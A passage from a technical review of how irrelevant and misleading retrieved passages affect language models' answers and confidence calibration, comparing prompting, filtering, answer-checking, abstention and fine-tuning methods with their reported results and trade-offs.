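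The table shows averages across three small models and two datasets. The last column shows how often the model abstained when two of the five passages were related to the question but didn't contain the answer. It covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from gold passages under the second prompt.

| Prompt | Answered, misleading context | Answered, gold passages only | Answered, gold and related passages | Abstained on questions it could answer |
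|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 58.2% | 91.7% | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| With an abstention rule | 41.6% | 79.3% | 79.0% | 8.7% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 76.0% | 11.5% |

The abstention rule reduced answers to misleading context by 16.6 points, but it also reduced answers to questions with gold passages by 12.4 points. The second reduction is less harmful than it looks. Setiawan examined the 378 cases in which the rule turned an answer from gold passages into an abstention. In 54% of them, the original answer was wrong by exact match, although some of those were near misses. In the other 173, the rule withheld a correct answer.

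The rule's effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Natural Questions, it made Phi-4-mini more cautious with both kinds of context. Phi's answer rate fell from 81.7% to 43.1% with misleading context and from 89.0% to 56.2% with gold passages. Llama-3.1-8B still answered most questions, with its rate falling from 82.7% to 74.3% with misleading context and from 94.4% to 89.4% with gold passages. Adding step-by-step reasoning did not lower Llama's 74.3% rate, and on HotpotQA it raised the model's answer rate with misleading context from 27.9% to 30.9%.

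The rule worked much better when no passage contained an answer. In such cases from Natural Questions, Phi answered 26.7% of the time with the simplest prompt and only 1.0% with the rule. This fits Setiawan's view that the models check whether the context contains an answer, not whether that answer is true.

With missing evidence, average ECE fell from 0.784 to 0.692 with the rule and 0.598 with step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all the responses in this condition were abstentions scored as correct, so the two lower values imply average confidence of about 30% and 40%. The models had become more confident in abstaining, which does not show whether they were less confident in wrong answers. With gold passages, ECE rose from 0.371 to 0.416 with the rule and 0.439 with step-by-step reasoning. Confidence ranked the responses only slightly better, with the area under the risk-coverage curve falling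 from 0.451 to 0.434 and 0.430.

### Which prompts are worth using

The prompt comparisons in these studies used older commercial models or open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Those models may have less to gain from an instruction to ignore irrelevant text. In *QMFOL*, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by less than 2 points with 20 distractors when it reasoned first, so an instruction could restore little. Prompts can still change the behaviour of recent commercial models a great deal. In Mohammadi's pilot, one sentence stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from filling gaps in its reference material, but that test measured unsupported claims, and the material was incomplete rather than irrelevant.

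| Prompt | Effect on accuracy | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore irrelevant information | Recovered part of the loss on GSM-IC | Not measured |
| Identify and ignore | Larger gains on GSM-IC, but similar gains without distractors | Not measured |
| System 2 Attention | Gains on three kinds of task with a 2023 model | Not measured |
| Corpus-in-Context | No consistent gain on NoisyBench | Not measured |
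| Noise-aware rules | Not reported | Lower ECE in all four models, worse ranking in most |
| Abstention rule | Fewer wrong answers, but some right ones lost | Ranking barely changed |

For math problems, the plain instruction is worth including because it is only one sentence long and did little harm on problems without irrelevant text. For retrieved passages, an abstention rule makes sense when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, but it offers limited protection against false passages that are well written. The noise-aware rules suit users who read the confidence percentages and want them less inflated, but a program that sorts answers by confidence could do worse with them.

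No prompt in the table has been shown to make a model less confident specifically in the errors that irrelevant text causes. Testing this would take few resources, even on commercial models. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial models because their study also involved fine-tuning and internal states, but the noise-aware prompt requires neither. Researchers could also run the GSM-IC confidence test suggested earlier with and without the instruction to ignore irrelevant information. If the instruction works as hoped, fewer right answers will turn wrong, and the model will be less confident in those that still do.

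## Filtering passages, checking answers and abstaining

With prompting alone, the model must handle distractors itself. The software around the model can also remove text from the input, check the answer, or withhold it. Each of these steps can stop a wrong answer from reaching the user, but can also prevent a correct one from doing so.

### Keeping an answer only if the passage supports it

Asked who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, Llama-2-13B gave the right answer from memory. It got the question wrong when a search added a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper Barrett. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, tried to catch such errors by testing for entailment, which means that one text implies another. Their filter has three steps:

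1. The model answers the question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without it.
2. A small classifier with 407 million parameters reads the passage and estimates the probability that it implies the answer the model gave with it.
3. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the closed-book answer.

If a question takes several steps, each intermediate answer must also pass the test. The filter works without training or access to the model's internals, but it requires a second answer to every question.

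Yoran and colleagues tested the filter on five datasets, using the top Google result as the passage. Without the filter, the passage raised Llama-2-13B's score on three datasets and lowered it on the other two, StrategyQA and a set of estimation questions called Fermi. With the filter, retrieval no longer lowered the score on any dataset, but the gains on the first three shrank because the filter also rejected useful passages.

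A test by Joren suggests why. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters, given the correct answer, accepted only 73% of the contexts that people had judged sufficient to answer a question. Of the contexts it accepted, 94% were sufficient. Entailment is therefore a strict test that can reject a passage that supplies one useful fact but does not imply the whole answer.

The filter works against irrelevant passages, because a passage about sourdough implies nothing about when the Titanic sailed. It gives little protection against misleading ones. A passage that dates the sailing to 1902 implies the answer 1902, so the system would return that answer.

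### Filtering sentence by sentence

A passage that contains the answer often contains distracting sentences too. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore built a filter called FILCO that selects sentences instead of whole passages. It works as follows:

1. For each training question, a program splits the retrieved passages into sentences and uses the known answer to pick the most useful one.
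2. One model learns to produce that sentence from the question and the full passages.
3. A second model learns to answer the question from the selected sentence.
4. For a new question, whose answer is unknown, the first model selects the text and the second model answers from it.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of picking the sentence in the first step. The simplest takes the first sentence that contains the answer. Another counts shared words, usually between the sentence and the answer. The third measures how much a sentence $t$ raises the probability that the model gives the right answer $o$ to the question $q$:

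$$f(t) = \frac{P(o \mid t, q)}{P(o \mid q)}$$

A value above 1 means the sentence makes the right answer more likely. The table shows the scores of FLAN-T5, a 3-billion-parameter model, when the search returned five passages.

| Dataset | All the text | Whole passages filtered | Sentences filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.6 | 52.9 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.1 |
| HotpotQA | 61.5 | 62.3 | 65.0 |
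| ELI5 (long answers) | 72.7 | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 88.0 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (conversation) | 64.8 | 64.6 | 66.0 |

Sentence filtering had the best score on all six datasets. With only the top passage, it raised scores by 0.2 to 8.6 points across FLAN-T5 and Llama 2 and shortened the input by 44% to 64%. Wang and colleagues also trained the models that received the full text, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

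The way a filter learned to choose sentences affects which useful ones it discards. One FEVER claim is that people began to domesticate horses around 2000 BCE. The retrieved passage mentions chariot burials from about 2000 BCE, and later gives evidence of domestication around 3500 BCE, which refutes the claim. The first method looks for sentences that contain the expected answer, and it selects nothing because no sentence contains the word "REFUTES". For fact checking, the second method compares sentences with the claim, so it selects the misleading sentence about burials. Only the third method selects the evidence of domestication around 3500 BCE.

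On FEVER as a whole, FLAN-T5 scored 80.9%, 86.4% and 95.8% with the three methods. On Natural Questions, the simple search for the answer scored highest, at 44.7%, compared with 30.0% for shared words and 39.9% for the probability ratio. An operator therefore has to choose the method for each task, and a bad choice can lower the score by about 15 points. Selecting a single sentence may also drop a fact that a multi-step question needs. With one passage, the gain on HotpotQA was only about 1 point, though Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task.

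### What filtering would do to confidence

Both studies scored only answers, but the calibration results of Liu and colleagues suggest how filtering might affect confidence. If a perfect filter removed every irrelevant passage, Llama-3.1-8B's calibration scores should match those it had without the irrelevant text.

| What the search returned | What the filter leaves | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
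| One gold and two irrelevant passages | The gold passage | 0.163 → 0.093 | 0.549 → 0.684 |
| Irrelevant passages only | Nothing | 0.273 → 0.538 | 0.738 → 0.587 |

Filtering should restore calibration when the retrieved text includes a gold passage. Without a gold passage, filtering would leave the model to answer from memory, and its closed-book answers were badly overconfident. The comparison between closed-book answers and answers given irrelevant text is less exact, since refusals may have improved the score with irrelevant text. Even so, a system that falls back on memory should not show the model's closed-book confidence unchanged. If no passage passes the filter, the system could treat that as a warning and lower the displayed confidence or abstain.

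### Checking the answer against memory

Setiawan tested two checks that compare the model's answer with its memory and abstain if they conflict. Both start with the prompt that tells the model to abstain when the context is insufficient. The system then applies these rules in order:

1. If the model abstains with the passages, the system abstains.
2. The system asks the same question without passages. If the model abstains or gives a confidence below 50, its memory is too weak to be useful, and the system keeps the answer from the passages.
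3. Otherwise, the system looks for a conflict. The first check compares the wording of the two answers. The second uses an entailment model to test whether any passage contradicts the closed-book answer.
4. If there is a conflict, the system abstains. If not, it keeps the answer from the passages.

Suppose a user asks when the Titanic set sail, and the model gives high confidence to whatever date it produces from memory. The correct date is 10 April 1912. The table shows what the first check would do.

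| Closed-book answer | Answer from the passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April 1912 | 10 April 1902 | Abstains and avoids an error |
| 14 April 1912 | 10 April 1912 | Abstains and loses a right answer |
| 10 April 1902 | 10 April 1902 | Gives a wrong answer |
| None | 10 April 1902 | Gives a wrong answer |

The next table gives results averaged over three small models and two datasets. The last two columns cover only questions that a model had answered correctly from gold passages with the abstention prompt, so the first figure for that prompt is 0 by definition.

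| Method | Answered, misleading context | Right answers lost, gold passages only | Right answers lost, gold and related passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention prompt alone | 41.6% | 0% | 8.7% |
| With comparison of answers | 13.3% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| With entailment check | 14.0% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

Both checks cut the answers to misleading context by about two thirds, but they also rejected many correct ones. The comparison of answers rejected half of the right answers even when every passage was a gold one. When Setiawan loosened it to require only a slight overlap in wording, the system still lost 40.4% of the right answers and let through more answers to misleading context (16.9%).

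Most of the loss comes from the models' unreliable memory. When the models answered without passages, their confidence averaged 91.4, so the cut-off of 50 rejected almost none of their answers. A confident but false memory could then override a gold passage, even though retrieval is meant to correct such memories. Setiawan confirmed this for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions by using the true answer in the entailment check instead of the closed-book one. With gold passages only, the share of right answers lost fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. This substitution is useful only for diagnosis, since a system that had the true answer would not need the model.

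Related passages caused a second problem that better memory did not fix. When two of the five passages were related but did not contain the answer, the check still lost 58.3% of Llama's right answers, even when it used the true answer. Setiawan suggests that the entailment model mistakes some related passages for contradictions. If so, a distractor could make the system withhold a right answer even if it did not mislead the language model.

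The checks also fail when the model's memory and the passages share an error, because there is no conflict to detect. Even with the entailment check, Llama answered 15 of the 202 questions from Natural Questions that came with misleading context. None of the answers was right, and 10 repeated the planted entity. Setiawan attributes these failures to agreement between memory and the passage, but that probably does not explain all of them, because a program picked the false entities at random and the model would seldom remember the same one. Some wrong answers may have passed the check because the model's memory was weak, or because the entailment model found no contradiction. Shared errors could be more common outside the laboratory, where a popular misconception may appear in both the training data and the search results.

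The checks can have almost no effect when a model rarely answers from memory. Phi-4-mini abstained on 95% of the HotpotQA questions without passages, so there was rarely an answer from memory to compare with the one it gave with passages. When the context was misleading, both checks lowered its answer rate only slightly, from 13.6% to 13.0%.

The calibration scores for these checks are misleading. Comparing answers lowered average ECE from 0.416 to 0.141 with gold passages but raised it from 0.739 to 0.948 with misleading context. Both changes mostly reflect how abstentions are scored. The system records a confidence of 0 whenever it abstains, which is well calibrated with gold passages, where abstaining counts as wrong, but badly calibrated with misleading context, where it counts as right. Confidence ranked the responses slightly less well with either check, as the area under the risk-coverage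 curve rose from 0.434 to about 0.45.

Setiawan did not test irrelevant passages. If such a passage turned a right closed-book answer into a wrong one, the two answers would differ, so the comparison would likely abstain. The filter of Yoran and colleagues would do better here because it would return the right closed-book answer. Neither method works for math word problems, because the distractor is part of the question and there is no closed-book version to compare.

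### Combining sufficiency with confidence

The methods so far follow a fixed rule. Joren's method instead estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong and lets the operator decide how much risk to accept. It has four steps:

1. A rating model called FLAMe reads the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens. If it judges any chunk sufficient to answer the question, it rates the whole context as sufficient.
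2. The system measures the answering model's confidence. For open models, it samples 20 answers and asks the model five times whether its answer is correct. For commercial models, it asks for the two most likely answers with their probabilities and keeps the better one.
3. A logistic regression combines the rating $s$, which is 1 for sufficient and 0 for insufficient, with the confidence $c$:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 s + b_2 c)}}$$

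4. The system abstains if the estimated risk is too high.

The weights $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ come from questions with known answers. A medical service might set a lower limit on risk than a writing tool would. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would be simpler, but it would lose the many right answers that models give in such cases.

Joren compared the combined score with confidence alone at equal coverage. On HotpotQA, adding the rating raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 27B's answers by more than 10% when the system answered only the safest questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5% when it answered about 70% of them. On Musique, where Gemma got 18.4% of all questions right, the fitted weight on the rating was zero and there was no gain.

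These results are good evidence that assessing the context separately can improve the ranking of answers, but they do not show that the method detects distraction. If a search returns a gold passage and two irrelevant ones, the context is still sufficient, so the rating stays the same even if the irrelevant text has misled the model. A misleading passage also counts as sufficient, because Joren's definition requires only that the context support a plausible answer. The rating is most useful when the search has found only irrelevant or related passages.

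### Comparing uncertainty with and without passages

Zhou and colleagues also leave the final decision to a threshold, but they first try to find out whether the model knows the answer. Their rule has two stages:

1. The system measures the model's uncertainty without passages, $U_{\text{LLM}}$, and with them, $U_{\text{RALM}}$. Low uncertainty without passages suggests that the model knows the answer. The change between the two indicates whether the passages have added knowledge or taken it away:

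$$\Delta U = U_{\text{RALM}} - U_{\text{LLM}}$$

2. The system uses these values to choose between the answer from memory and the answer from the passages. Only if neither source seems to supply the answer does it apply a second threshold and abstain when uncertainty is too high.

The correction function of Soudani and colleagues, described earlier, also compares answers generated with and without documents, but it rescales the uncertainty instead of choosing between the answers.

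Zhou and colleagues tested the rule on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, using ten related passages that did not contain the answer. They had trained one version with unhelpful passages to answer if it knew the answer and otherwise to say that it didn't know. They had trained the other with gold passages and correct answers. The table covers questions that Qwen2.5-7B should have been able to answer from memory.

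| Training and rule | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful passages, no rule | 57.2% | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| Unhelpful passages, single threshold | 44.0% | 9.8% | 46.2% |
| Unhelpful passages, two stages | 76.5% | 5.9% | 17.6% |
| Gold passages, no rule | 65.8% | 34.2% | 0% |
| Gold passages, single threshold | 51.7% | 24.0% | 24.3% |
| Gold passages, two stages | 71.6% | 17.8% | 10.6% |

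A single threshold prevented some errors by refusing more questions. The two-stage rule prevented more errors and gave more right answers, because it could fall back on the model's answer from memory. The published scores for the untrained model are inconsistent with each other, so it is not in the table.

The test favours this rule because ignoring the passages was always the best policy. Without passages, the two versions got 71.1% and 75.0% of the same questions right, about as many as with the rule, but made more errors. The main test does not show how often the rule would ignore a gold passage. Zhou and colleagues chose the thresholds on a development set, and they may not suit other collections of documents.

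The rule could fail when a distractor lowers uncertainty. In tests by Soudani and colleagues, Mistral-7B's samples became almost unanimous when the model was given a random document. If those samples agreed on a wrong answer, $\Delta U$ would be strongly negative and the rule could classify the document as helpful.

### Training the model

Operators who can change a model's parameters can also fine-tune it. Liu and colleagues had each model write several responses to HotpotQA questions with distracting passages. They kept responses that judged the passages correctly, followed their rules for noisy context and gave confidence that fitted the result. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 of these lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average ECE from 0.411 to 0.266 and raised its AUROC from 0.605 to 0.751. Both scores were better than with their noise-aware prompt, and accuracy held steady or rose in three of the four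 models. ECE fell among the questions covered by each rule, including the rule for irrelevant passages. The gains also held with real search results, although one model's AUROC barely changed (0.684 to 0.685).

Training can also target accuracy. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions with a mixture of top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages. When given random passages at test time, the trained model did about as well as one trained and tested without retrieval, and it still benefited from useful passages.

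*Lost in the Noise* reports that fine-tuning on its own examples lowered accuracy in most tests, apparently because the models lost skills they already had. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of supplying them, worked better. The researchers gave one reward for a right answer and another, called the rationale-aware reward, when the model quoted or paraphrased the helpful text in a marked span of its response. A judge model compared the span with a reference.

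With related distractors, adding the second reward raised the average score of all three models by about 2 points over rewarding right answers alone. The largest reported gain, from 35.7 to 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, is a miscalculation. The harmonic mean of the 11 underlying scores is 44.6 rather than 55.5, still well above the 38.1 reached with the answer reward alone. The researchers did not test how the second reward affects calibration.

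### Costs and benefits

The methods were tested on different models and questions, so the figures in the table show the trade-off within each method but cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it needs | Errors prevented | Good answers lost | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment filter | One extra answer and a small classifier | Retrieval no longer lowered accuracy on two datasets | Some of the gains from useful passages | Not measured |
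| FILCO | Two trained models and many questions with known answers | Scores rose by 0.2 to 8.6 points with one passage | Depends on how it selects sentences | Not measured |
| Comparison with memory | One extra answer | Answers to misleading context fell from 41.6% to 13.3% | 49.8% of right answers with gold passages | Slightly worse ranking |
| Entailment check against memory | One extra answer and an entailment model | The same answers fell from 41.6% to 14.0% | 31.0% of right answers with gold passages | Slightly worse ranking |
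| Sufficiency and confidence | A rating model, a confidence score and some known answers | Up to about 10% higher accuracy at equal coverage | Set by the operator | Better ranking in most tests |
| Two-stage rule | Uncertainty with and without passages, and known answers to set thresholds | Wrong answers fell from 15.8% to 5.9% in the best version | Not shown for gold passages | Not reported for the final answers |
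| Fine-tuning by Liu and colleagues | Access to the model's parameters and about 2,000 examples | Accuracy about level or better in three of four models | Accuracy fell in one model | Better ECE and AUROC in all four models |
| Rationale-aware reward | Access to the parameters, a judge model and reference texts | About 2 points with related distractors | Some scores on single datasets fell | Not measured |

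For a commercial model that often receives irrelevant passages, the entailment filter is a sensible first choice. It requires generating one more answer, and the user still gets an answer from memory when the filter rejects a passage. Where a wrong answer is much worse than none, adding a sufficiency rating to the confidence score makes more sense than the checks against memory, which lose too many right answers. For an operator who can train the model and wants to show users a percentage, the fine-tuning by Liu and colleagues has the best evidence, though an ECE of 0.266 means that confidence and accuracy still differ by almost 27 points on average.
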